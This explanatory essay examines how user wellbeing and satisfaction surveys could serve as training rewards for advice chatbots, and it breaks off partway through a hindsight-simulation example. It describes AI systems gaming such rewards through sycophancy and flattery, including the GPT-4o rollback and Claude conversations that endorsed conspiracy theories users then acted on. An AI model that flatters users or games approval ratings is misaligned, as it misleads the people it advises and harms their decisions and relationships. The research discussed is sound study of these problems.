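# Training AI on user-reported wellbeing: how satisfaction surveys work as a reward signal and how they can be gamed

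## What it means to train an AI on how users say they feel

A wellbeing-based reward is a training reward that developers compute from users' reports of how they feel or how their lives are going. Some researchers propose it for chatbots that people consult about their jobs, health and relationships, where the usual signals are clicks, return visits and thumbs up. Users may report their mood or satisfaction with life. They may also report whether they felt respected during the conversation and whether they experienced felt empowerment, which means feeling more capable or more in charge of their choices afterwards.

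Suppose an advice chatbot ends some conversations by asking, "Did this conversation leave you feeling respected and more able to decide for yourself?" The user picks a number from 1 to 5. A man asks this chatbot whether he should quit his job. Before any training on the survey, the chatbot might tell him that he has clearly outgrown the place, or it might ask how many months he could live on his savings.

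### From an answer to a reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by making its outputs more likely when they get a higher reward, which is a number. The system being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs, is called the policy. In the example, the policy is the chatbot and its outputs are replies. If replies about having outgrown the place tend to get 5s and replies that ask about savings tend to get 3s, RL makes the first kind more common, whatever reasons the users had for their ratings.

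Surveys yield far fewer scores than training needs, so developers usually put a second model in between. This reward model learns, from the answers that did come in, to predict the feedback any output would receive, and its prediction then serves as the reward. The best-known version of the arrangement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learns from people's preferences between replies. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces its roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Its core objective, as Lambert describes it, is to optimise a proxy reward for human preferences while limiting how far the model drifts. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

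E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here x is the user's message, y is the policy's reply, r is the reward model's prediction, and E is the average over many conversations. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, π₀. The whole second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its weight. When β is high the chatbot hardly changes, and lowering it lets the chatbot change more to raise the predicted score. The formula uses r as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the man's actual welfare, which the formula does not include.

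Researchers first developed RL on problems with little or no gap between proxy and goal, such as winning a game or using the least energy. In those problems, the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. Lambert points out that human preferences break this assumption. They change with experience and with how a screen displays the options, and a reward model at best compresses many dimensions of preference into one scale. A 4 from the man with the job might reflect relief, politeness or a clearer head, but the training data contains only the number.

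Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The chatbot's survey score might track users' wellbeing quite well before training optimises for it and badly afterwards, because training favours any reply that raises the score. Feedback gaming occurs when replies raise the score without improving what the feedback is meant to measure, or while harming it. It requires no intention on the chatbot's part. The most familiar form is sycophancy, meaning unjustified agreement, praise or endorsement that pleases the user. Any wellbeing-based reward therefore raises the question of whether a higher score still means better-off users after training.

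### Four kinds of signal

Companies already collect a good deal of feedback, and "what users want" can refer to quite different records of it.

Behaviour is what users do without being asked a question, such as clicking, spending time in the product and returning to it. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. The company does track whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as evidence of usefulness. That is a fair reading of many return visits, but a user can also come back every night because he still can't decide what to do about his job. *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, by the essayist amandango, argues more generally that behaviour is often a terrible guide to what is good for people over time. Binge-watching a series instead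 of reading a book is a familiar example.

Behaviour can also mislead when the aim is only to predict satisfaction. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a model that uses people's behaviour on the page to estimate how satisfied they are with AI Overviews, the generated summaries in search results. To catch misreadings, the method removes a behaviour signal and measures how much the satisfaction estimate changes. Training then rewards the model for interpreting the influential signals correctly, since misreading one can distort the prediction.

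Instant approval is a thumbs up, a thumbs down or an emoji reaction to a single output. It also includes the comparisons in ordinary RLHF, where a rater picks the better of two replies. This feedback is easy to collect and easy to train on, because it comes attached to the text it judges. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that a thumbs up or down allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has otherwise opted out. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* recounts that OpenAI used thumbs data as an additional reward signal in a 2025 update of GPT-4o, which it soon withdrew because the model flattered users.

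A satisfaction survey asks users to judge a single item, such as a post or video, or a whole session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sometimes asks "How is Claude doing this session?", and Anthropic says that a response records only the rating. Answering takes a little more thought than clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, but the user is still rating the product.

In a wellbeing report, users describe themselves. A dashboard proposed by amandango would collect these reports after each interaction and publicly rank AI applications. Its questions draw on several theories of wellbeing and include how the interaction made the person feel, whether it made them feel more able to make their own choices, and what they were trying to achieve and how far they got. Wellbeing reports can overlap with satisfaction surveys. OpenAI's *Managing impact surveys in workspace analytics* includes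 an item on whether ChatGPT Edu, the version for education, "increases my satisfaction with my work or learning", which is partly about the tool and partly about the person's life.

Most of the evidence on how training affects feedback concerns instant approval and satisfaction surveys, and very little concerns wellbeing reports. How far the findings apply to wellbeing reports depends on why the other signals failed when they did. If they failed because people were asked while still enjoying the conversation, the question about respect and deciding for oneself has the same weakness as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, because it is asked at the same moment. If they failed because of what people were asked to judge, better wording might help. A report three weeks later differs from a thumbs rating in both its timing and what it asks people to judge, so experiments with thumbs ratings are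 a weaker guide to it.

### The case for a wellbeing objective

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in detail for changing the target in *Position*. It is a position paper for ICML, a machine-learning conference, so it defends a proposal and does not report a trained system. They don't object to RLHF for tasks where people can judge success at once, such as working code or a clear explanation. They argue that personal advice is different because what users want to hear often differs from what serves them.

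Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals and keeps hearing that the other person is probably just busy. Each reply may be reasonable on its own, but weeks of them can delay an honest look at the situation, and labels on single replies will never capture that harm. The example also illustrates their definition of wellbeing, which is the extent to which an interaction supports a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes. This can include discomfort now, as in an athlete's training.

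They make the fairly modest request that providers offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode, and optimise and evaluate it for long-term wellbeing. The design of such a mode depends on three choices, which current systems make by default.

- **When** is the horizon. Today success is whatever the user endorses at the end of the turn. A wellbeing mode would look at delayed outcomes such as regret, clarity and progress towards goals, and would judge whole courses of conversation.
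- **Who** is the question of whose interests count. A score from the current user leaves out the partner or colleague under discussion, as well as effects on shared facts and differences in which groups of users get affirmed or challenged.
- **How** is the assistant's role. The user would pick between a concierge that does the task, a collaborator that thinks along and a coach that challenges. The assistant could disagree, but it would have to give its reasons, and the user could overrule it.

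For measurement, the paper suggests opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, first for evaluation and, "where validated", as training signals. Established questionnaires such as the PERMA Profiler, which measures several dimensions of flourishing, and the Satisfaction with Life Scale could support studies of a mode as a whole. The paper also compares the resources that possible training signals would require. Markers that can be scored on a single reply, such as whether it invites the user to take another person's perspective, require the least, though someone would first have to show that they predict outcomes that matter. A model that predicts a conversation's eventual outcome from its early part requires more. The method that requires the most compares whole courses of conversation and favors those that end in less regret, which means gathering outcomes over time.

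This target covers more than any survey does. Anderson and colleagues count more accurate beliefs among the outcomes they care about. They also want truthfulness, calibrated uncertainty and agency to be separate training targets, with explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement. The chatbot with its one question about respect and choice would have a much narrower target.

The paper answers several objections. One is that a wellbeing objective would make assistants intrusive or moralising. The authors reply that users can stay in the ordinary mode. They answer the charge of paternalism by pointing to choice and transparency, but concede that defaults and labels can still steer people who have opted in. Another objection is that product design could fix the problem without any change to training. The authors respond that design features would constantly have to counteract a model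 whose training favours short-term approval.

The most important objection to a wellbeing-based reward is that follow-up answers may be biased and sparse, and that collecting them at scale may encourage surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept this difficulty but reply that the current alternative is optimising for engagement and retention, which nobody audits for their long-run effects. This seems right, but it supports evaluating models with follow-ups more strongly than training on them. The paper gives no criterion for when a follow-up counts as validated, and a questionnaire that was accurate before training could lose its accuracy under training, as Goodhart's law describes. Anderson and colleagues warn that optimising proxies for long-term flourishing can produce reward hacking, but they do not show that their own preferred measures would escape it.

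### What laboratories say they do

A laboratory can use a survey to train a model or to evaluate a finished one. Training adjusts the model to raise its survey score, while evaluation measures a model that wasn't trained to raise that score. The distinction is slightly less clear if a company builds ten candidates and releases whichever scores best, because selection also favors higher scores, though usually less strongly than training does.

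OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint project with the MIT Media Lab, combined an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with user surveys. The MIT team also ran a four-week randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 participants reported on their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. Extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes, though the researchers do not treat the link as causal. They also caution that self-reports may not capture what people feel. They present these reports as findings to guide developers and do not describe any reward based on them.

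OpenAI has come closest to describing a training use in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its account of the GPT-4o rollback. It said it was revising how it collects and incorporates feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but not what it would ask users, when it would ask, or whether the answers would become a reward. In an August 2025 post, it wrote about improving how it measures real-world usefulness over the long term, which concerns measurement rather than training.

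Anthropic has trained its chatbot, Claude, for users' wellbeing without using their reports of it as the reward. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled a million conversations and identified roughly 38,000 in which people sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these, and in 25% of those about relationships. The company then wrote synthetic relationship scenarios, had Claude produce two responses to each, and had a separate instance of Claude grade them against the company's written account of how Claude should behave. Sycophancy in relationship guidance fell by half from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, although much else changed between the two models and Anthropic makes no causal claim. The AI grader supplied the reward, and users' thumbs ratings were used only afterwards, as a source of real conversations for stress tests.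 The researchers suggest follow-up interviews to learn what happens to people who take Claude's advice. In a notice about interviews it conducted in December 2025, Anthropic says it will use the answers for research and to "improve our models and services", which could include training, though the notice does not specify this.

The start-up Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot built solely for mental health support. The most detailed public description of its reward is in Nebius' *Training Ash, Slingshot AI’s foundation LLM for psychology*, which is promotional material from the firm that rents Slingshot its computing power. According to Nebius, the reward gives the most weight to a model trained on clinical experts' comparisons. It also includes user ratings, return visits, cues in users' language and scores from a general-purpose language model acting as judge. Slingshot's own press release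 on Business Wire mentions only "immediate and longer-term signals". Nebius does not list users' reports of their symptoms as part of the reward, but cites them as results from a ten-week study by New York University and Slingshot, in which 76% of users reported less depression.

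## What questions about respect and empowerment measure

To rate his conversation, the man who is thinking of quitting his job has to decide what the question means, recall the relevant parts of the conversation, form a judgement and turn it into a number from 1 to 5. He may then raise the number a little out of politeness.

The sample question is harder to answer than it needs to be because it asks about both respect and deciding for oneself but allows only one answer. If the chatbot was courteous but the user is no closer to a decision, they might choose 3 as a compromise, or 5 because they remember the courtesy. Survey designers call such questions double-barrelled and advise splitting them. Even after a split, people can combine several judgements in one rating.

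*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) measures this in 432 customer chat sessions. A model read what the customers had typed and scored five aspects of each session without seeing the 1-to-5 ratings they gave later. Its scores for overall satisfaction, the outcome and the agent each had a correlation of about 0.65 with the customers' ratings, where 1 would mean that both ranked the sessions identically. The correlation was 0.56 for the product and −0.54 for effort, so customers who had to work harder tended to give lower ratings. These aspects overlap, and the correlations can't show how much each one contributes. Less effort is better for a customer in a refund dispute, but when a chatbot gives advice, effort can be part of the help, as it is when the man works out how many months he could live on his savings. A reward that falls with effort would teach the chatbot to stop asking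 questions that require this kind of work.

### Candidate questions

The dashboard amandango proposed has three kinds of questions, and Anderson and colleagues suggest standard questionnaires about life as a whole. All of them could supply a number for training, but the numbers would measure different things.

| What users report | Example wording | How a high score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary feeling | "How did this interaction make you feel?" | The user is relieved to hear what he hoped to hear |
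| Satisfaction of a psychological need | "This interaction made me feel more able to make my own choices" | The user's confidence rests on false information |
| Goal attainment | "To what extent did you achieve it?", after users say what they were trying to do | The goal itself was a bad one |
| Life as a whole | "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" | The chatbot had nothing to do with it |

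Feelings are the easiest to collect. Wu, Walker and colleagues (2017) analysed posts from ECHO, an app whose users wrote privately about daily events and gave each post a happiness score from 1 to 9. Each score applies to one event, much as a training reward applies to one conversation. But useful news can be unpleasant. If the man learns that his savings would last two months, an honest answer about how he feels will lower the reward for the reply that told him.

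The item about making one's own choices fits self-determination theory, which bases wellbeing on three needs. Wu and colleagues summarise these as our assessments of our competence, autonomy and social connection, which psychologists usually call relatedness. Felt empowerment covers competence and autonomy. Since the theory concerns how people assess themselves, a sincere report of feeling more capable is fairly direct evidence about one part of wellbeing, even if the person overestimates their ability. It doesn't show whether they can actually make better choices.

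It is less clear what a question about respect measures. The Effective Altruism Forum post *history of the theory of well being* describes how the psychologist Abraham Maslow divided the need for esteem into a lower kind, which includes respect from others, status, recognition and attention, and a higher kind, which includes self-respect, competence, mastery and independence. A chatbot can easily give attention and praise, so training on answers to a question about "feeling respected" rewards flattery unless the wording points towards self-respect. "Did the assistant take your own reasons seriously?" would be more specific, although a model could learn to give that impression too.

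An advantage of asking about goals is that users set their own standard before applying it. If the man wrote that he wanted to find out whether he could afford to quit, his answer about whether he succeeded would depend less on his mood. But any goal he names counts, so if he wanted a cutting resignation letter and got one, he would have fully achieved his goal.

The Satisfaction with Life Scale consists of five statements about one's life, each rated from 1 to 7. The PERMA Profiler covers positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Answers to short multiple-choice questions about happiness or purpose are associated with outcomes outside the survey, including the risk of dying, and different questions often produce broadly similar answers. But this evidence concerns how people's lives are going. A single conversation barely changes a person's satisfaction with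 life, while a new job or an illness can change it a lot, so a developer would need a very large number of answers to detect a chatbot's effect. The scales are therefore better suited to studying a whole system than to scoring single conversations.

In amandango's essay, short-term self-reports are a compromise. Following people for years would be ideal but difficult, while automated tests of model behaviour are easy to run but have to be shown to correlate with wellbeing. Self-reports after each interaction are fairly easy to collect and "should reasonably track what we care about", though the essay offers no evidence that they do. It also recommends a suite of measures, partly because nobody knows which theory of wellbeing is right and partly because one measure may catch what another misses. A suite helps when the questions fail for different reasons, but much less when the same person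 answers all of them in the same minute, since a good mood or a false belief can raise every score together.

What a study appears to find can also depend on the measure it uses. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) reviews research on the systems that select posts and videos, and reports conflicting evidence on whether social media helps or harms wellbeing. It says the evidence conflicts partly because researchers have defined wellbeing differently, using self-esteem, life satisfaction, civic engagement, social capital and even user satisfaction to represent it. The review also describes measuring wellbeing in a working product as still an open problem.

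User satisfaction seems to be a poor measure of wellbeing. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Marker, Lehman and Schwartz, 2026) examined book reviews, where people respond at length to content that is the same for every reader. Star ratings and the positivity of the text correlated only loosely with most facets of wellbeing that reviewers expressed. The correlation was stronger for immediate, hedonic wellbeing (pleasure) than for lasting, eudaimonic wellbeing (purpose and growth). Among the books' themes, values and institutions such as religion correlated with more expressed meaning (0.35), and human drives correlated with more expressed accomplishment (0.26). Incivility and a focus on the past correlated with slightly lower wellbeing.

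These associations come from what people chose to write about books, and a reviewer who writes that a novel gave her life meaning may not have changed her life. The finding still supports asking about wellbeing separately from satisfaction, because a developer who relies on satisfaction scores will probably learn more about pleasure than about purpose.

### Where self-reports go wrong

Even a well-chosen question has the general weaknesses of self-report. One is that answers depend on mood. After an argument with his boss, the man might give 2 to a conversation that he would have given 4 on a Saturday. These differences would average out over many users if moods varied at random, but people who ask about quitting their jobs are probably in a worse mood than people who ask for recipes. A chatbot can also lift someone's mood with a compliment just before the survey appears.

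The order of questions matters for a similar reason. People who have just been asked how stressful their job is will have it in mind when they rate their lives. Survey designers can shuffle the questions to spread this effect across them. They have less control in a chat, because the last thing the user reads before the survey is a reply from the chatbot being trained, and that reply can affect the rating as an earlier question would.

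People also use the same scale differently. One user gives a 5 whenever nothing went wrong, and another saves it for conversations that changed her mind. A developer can remove this difference, if it is constant, by comparing each person's answers with her earlier ones, but only if the developer can tell which answers came from the same person.

A deeper problem is that people can adapt to their circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live with long deprivation may learn to be content with very little, which makes their reported satisfaction a bad guide to how well off they are. Similarly, a person who has let a chatbot write all her difficult messages for a year may say she feels in charge of her choices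 because she no longer expects to write those messages herself.

Habituation is slightly different, because people who later report feeling no better after an improvement can be describing their feelings accurately. Anderson and colleagues cite evidence that people get used to improvements, so a short-term gain in wellbeing may not last. People don't get used to everything, though. Long-term unemployment, for example, tends to keep reported wellbeing low. A developer therefore can't correct for adaptation by adding a fixed amount to everyone's score.

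### What a change of wording does

There is some experimental evidence on how far better wording can help. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested whether changing the question changes the standard people judge by. They used a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. Each move subtracts a point, a coin adds a point and reaching the goal adds 50. Participants learned the scoring and then compared pairs of short paths.

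A person can judge a path by the points it collects or by the quality of the decisions. For a path σ made up of steps t, the researchers write these standards as

partial return(σ) = Σ r_t

regret(σ) = Σ [ V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t) ]

Here r_t is the number of points at step t, V\*(s_t) is the highest total a player can expect from position s_t onwards, and Q\*(s_t, a_t) is the highest total he can expect if he makes move a_t there. Regret is zero when every move was the best one available. In the researchers' lottery example, partial return captures that winning is better than losing, while regret captures that buying the ticket was a mistake.

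An RLHF algorithm has to assume one of these standards. If it assumes partial return, it takes the probability that someone prefers path 1 to path 2 to be

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic( partial return(σ₁) − partial return(σ₂) )

where the logistic function turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If people were actually judging the decisions, the algorithm will misread their answers and may learn the wrong reward.

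The control group saw the question "Which path do you prefer?" Another group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to evoke partial return, and a third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to evoke regret. Each group had nine people. The question about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift towards partial return. The question about decision-making produced a slight shift towards regret that wasn't statistically significant. Rewards learned from either set of answers led to near-optimal play more often than rewards learned from the control group's answers.

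A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would weigh where the vehicle ended up as well as the points along the way. The answers didn't shift significantly towards that standard, but did shift significantly towards regret, which the researchers hadn't intended. In other experiments, training participants to apply a particular standard changed their answers more reliably within the same game.

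Each group had only nine or ten people, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. The participants also knew exactly how the game was scored, while real decisions such as quitting a job have no set scoring. The unintended shift seems the most relevant result for a wellbeing survey. Replacing "Did you feel better?" with "Did this help you decide well?" may change what people judge, but the designer has to test whether they now judge what she intended.

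People may also answer differently once they know what their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to earlier studies in which annotators changed their judgements because they believed that a system would learn from them. A user who knows that the survey trains the chatbot might use his ratings to encourage the behaviour he wants, instead of reporting how he feels.

### Feeling empowered and being empowered

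Suppose that a developer solved all of these problems, so that users reported exactly how empowered they felt. Their reports could still differ from how empowered they were. The best evidence on the gap comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic, ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. They define situational disempowerment by outcomes. People are disempowered to the extent that

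- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- their value judgements are not authentically their own, or
- their actions depart from their values.

The paper gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince him that the forest, which has endangered species, is degraded scrubland. It might pressure him into ranking economic needs above nature when he does not really hold that view. Or he might understand the facts and care about the forest, but submit a public comment the assistant drafted that misstates his position.

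Under this definition, losing a skill isn't disempowering in itself, and the researchers compare it to giving up navigation by the stars once one has GPS. Deferring to someone isn't necessarily disempowering either. On the other hand, a person who acts very effectively on values that someone else has manipulated is disempowered, and he may well feel in charge. (In reinforcement learning, "empowerment" can also mean a formal measure of how much an agent's actions influence its future, which doesn't involve feelings.)

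Transcripts rarely reveal a person's authentic values, so the study mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of the three harms. The researchers sampled 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out those with little relevance, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,000 or so from none to severe. The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with a hundred million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

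The team also looked for signs that harm had occurred, which they call actualised disempowerment. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of them kept believing the theories. Others sent messages Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". These rates probably understate the harm, since it doesn't appear in the transcript if users never notice it or never come back to complain.

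Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of thumbs up than the average rated conversation, for all three kinds of potential. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was substantially lower than average in conversations with signs that users' value judgements or actions had actually been distorted.

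We would expect this pattern if people can't see that they are mistaken but can notice that they regret something. It also partly reflects how the researchers detected harm. Their signs of distorted action include expressions of regret, and someone who has just told the chatbot that it made him do something stupid is unlikely to give it a thumbs up. Their signs of adopted beliefs include remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which are already a kind of praise. The result for value judgements is even weaker, because the team found no confirmed example to check that classifier against. The higher ratings for disempowerment potential are less affected by these problems, and they are the more useful finding.

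Users rated whole conversations, so they may have been approving of something other than the risky reply. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less disempowering answer. The researchers found the pattern across all domains, so the difference between technical and personal topics doesn't explain it. In a check on 50 conversations, the main classifiers matched a human's exact severity rating about 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

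Disempowerment potential in the rated conversations also rose over the year, sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. A developer tracking a survey score over time would have the same trouble telling whether the model or the respondents had changed.

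These users rated their conversations with a thumbs up or down, but no one asked them whether they felt more able to make their own choices. Many of those who had adopted a conspiracy theory would probably have said yes, because they believed they finally understood their situation. Some of those who had asked Claude for a script might have said no, even if they approved of the script. A question about empowerment could therefore detect overreliance better than thumbs ratings do, but false beliefs no better. This is a guess that an experiment would have to test.

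### Does a trained preference model reward disempowerment?

User ratings affect a chatbot's behaviour only if laboratories use them in training, and laboratories seldom use raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested a preference model, a reward model that learns from comparisons between replies. Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

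The researchers first had Claude write 3,600 conversations that might lead a model to give a disempowering reply, such as ones where the user asks to be told what to do. They kept the 360 that worked best on a smaller model instructed to be disempowering. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether each reply supported disempowerment. In best-of-N sampling, the researchers took N of the replies and selected the one the preference model scored highest. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores. For comparison, they repeated the selection with one artificial preference model that always avoided disempowering replies and another that always chose them.

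The standard preference model didn't change the share of disempowering replies by much as N grew. This is less worrying than the thumbs data alone would suggest, but it also means that a model trained on broader criteria didn't reliably discourage disempowerment. The researchers conclude that developers should build preference models that explicitly account for empowerment. The test can't show what would happen if answers to an empowerment question supplied that signal, and the 360 prompts were deliberately extreme. Choosing among 32 replies also optimizes the score less strongly than RL, which can make rare replies common.

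The grader in this test was noisy. It sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, which could have hidden a real effect. In other cases it separated replies with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". That phrase may remind the man that the decision is his and make him feel more in charge, but it doesn't tell him how long his savings will last. If the phrase raises survey scores, training on those scores can make him feel more empowered without changing the advice or his understanding of his situation.

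Someone who holds a false belief thinks it's true, so he can't report the error, however carefully the question is worded. A developer who cares whether users' beliefs are accurate has to check them against something other than the users' reports. People are better able to report that a decision didn't reflect their values, as the messages of regret show, but they often realize this only after acting on it. Trials that follow users for weeks can catch these cases when a survey at the end of a chat would miss them.

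## Immediate answers and later outcomes

A woman is furious that her sister sold their late father's car without asking. She has written a message calling her sister a thief and asks a chatbot whether to send it. The chatbot might tell her that anyone would be angry and sharpen the wording, or it might suggest that she wait a day and ask her sister what happened. The chatbot's developer can ask her to rate the advice after five minutes or after a month, and her ratings might look like this (the numbers are invented).

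| Advice | Rating after five minutes | Rating after one month |
|---|---|---|
| Send the message | 5 | 2 |
| Ask your sister first | 3 | 4 |

Training on the five-minute ratings makes the first reply more common, while training on the one-month ratings makes it rarer. After five minutes, the woman's sister may not have read the message, so the woman can only rate the advice by how she expects things to go and by her relief at hearing that she is right. A month later, she knows whether her sister apologised or stopped answering the phone.

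Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, give this difference a mathematical form. In a simplified version, their two quantities are

foresight value = Σ b(o) · U(o)

hindsight value = Σ p(o) · U(o)

Here o is a possible outcome, U(o) is how good it would be for the user, b(o) is the probability she gives it after talking to the chatbot, and p(o) is a probability that doesn't depend on what the chatbot told her. Suppose an apology is worth 1 to her, a lasting rift is worth −1, and the message has a 20% chance of producing an apology and an 80% chance of a rift. The hindsight value of sending it is then −0.6. If the chatbot's encouragement raises her estimate of the chance of an apology from 50% to 80%, the foresight value rises from 0 to 0.6, but the hindsight value is still −0.6. Training on five-minute ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for making people optimistic.

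A single late rating can also mislead, since one woman in five gets her apology and will probably praise the advice. Averaging over many users evens out that kind of luck, but it doesn't remove optimism that the chatbot itself produces.

### Approval within minutes

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the three experiments closest to the angry message, with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that either endorsed or condemned what the participant had done.

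Participants whose chatbot endorsed them felt more in the right than the other participants did, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale (25%). They were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 0.49 points on a seven-point scale (10%). They also rated the quality of the replies 9% higher and their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher.

In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves on the side of a dispute that Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The effects on their sense of being right and their willingness to make amends were larger here. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

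According to a 2025 preprint of the same article, the researchers told the critical version in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap in ratings could therefore come from people disliking a scolding. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included one. In that study, 500 people chatted briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels and in random order, and then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected from random picking. A dislike of scolding can't easily explain that result, because people could have picked the neutral AI.

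Cheng and colleagues asked all their questions right after the reply, so they measured intentions to make up and don't know who did. Nobody judged who was at fault in the real conflicts either, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. But the same survey recorded both the high ratings and the drop in willingness to repair the relationship, so its timing is only part of the problem. A five-minute survey can reveal some warning signs if it includes questions about more than the quality of the advice, although a developer would have to know whether an apology was due before using the answer as a reward.

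### What trials find weeks later

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute with a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Everyone filled in mood and wellbeing questionnaires before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later. By then, 75.6% of the advice group said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

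Immediately after the conversation, the advice group did slightly worse than the hobby group on a score that combined the questionnaires (difference −0.09, 95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (interval −0.07 to 0.04), which is compatible with no difference. Talking about hobbies had cheered people up for a while, but they then returned roughly to where they had started.

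A developer who trained on the first of these scores would reward the chatbot for changing the subject. The woman with the angry message would feel better after talking about her garden for 20 minutes, but she would be no closer to a decision about her sister. Training on the follow-up score would avoid this mistake but would give the model very little to learn from. Neither instructing it to be more cautious nor instructing it to give more concrete steps affected later wellbeing. Giving it personal details about the user raised the follow-up score by 0.05 compared with advice given without them, but the advice still did no better than the chat about hobbies.

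The trial by Luettgau and colleagues had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either kind of conversation is better than none. Each person also had only one conversation, and a filter removed potentially harmful replies. Both limits make large lasting effects, good or bad, less likely.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tracked people's preferences over 20 daily sessions with a chatbot. They used steering vectors, which push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, to set how strongly the chatbot sought or avoided a relationship with the user, and they varied whether it had access to earlier chats. According to a summary of the results in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), relationship-seeking behaviour had some effects on users'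 attachment. Access to earlier chats had no effect on users' social and emotional health, but it made them see the chatbot more as a friend than as a tool, a change that a survey would have detected by asking about the chatbot but not by asking about the user's life.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports on a four-week trial by an MIT team and draws on more than 300,000 messages. The researchers treated emotional dependence and problematic use separately to examine how each relates to loneliness. A user can be content with every conversation and still become more dependent, which is the main reason to ask about more than satisfaction. The trial also linked heavy use to worse outcomes, but this link is harder to interpret because lonely people may have used the chatbot more to begin with.

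The same doubt applies to *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. It links sustained AI companionship with less contact with other people and, through that, with lower wellbeing. But these users chose to have an AI companion, and someone already withdrawing from friends may well seek one out.

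These studies give good evidence that people approve of replies that make them surer of themselves, and decent evidence that a single conversation has little effect on wellbeing weeks later. None of them tested whether the replies people rate highest immediately are the ones that leave them worse off later, which is the most important question for training.

### Showing the outcome before the rating

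Liang and colleagues did test this step, in a setting simple enough to calculate how well off the user ends up. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), avoids the wait by simulating what happens next. In their shopping task, it works like this:

1. A simulated customer asks the chatbot about three products whose features he can't see. He may need a television with 8K resolution, for instance.
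2. The chatbot, which can see the features, answers him, and he buys one of the products or none.
3. A simulator shows him the consequence, such as a television without 8K.
4. He compares this experience with another one and picks the better of the two, and the chatbot trains on his choices.

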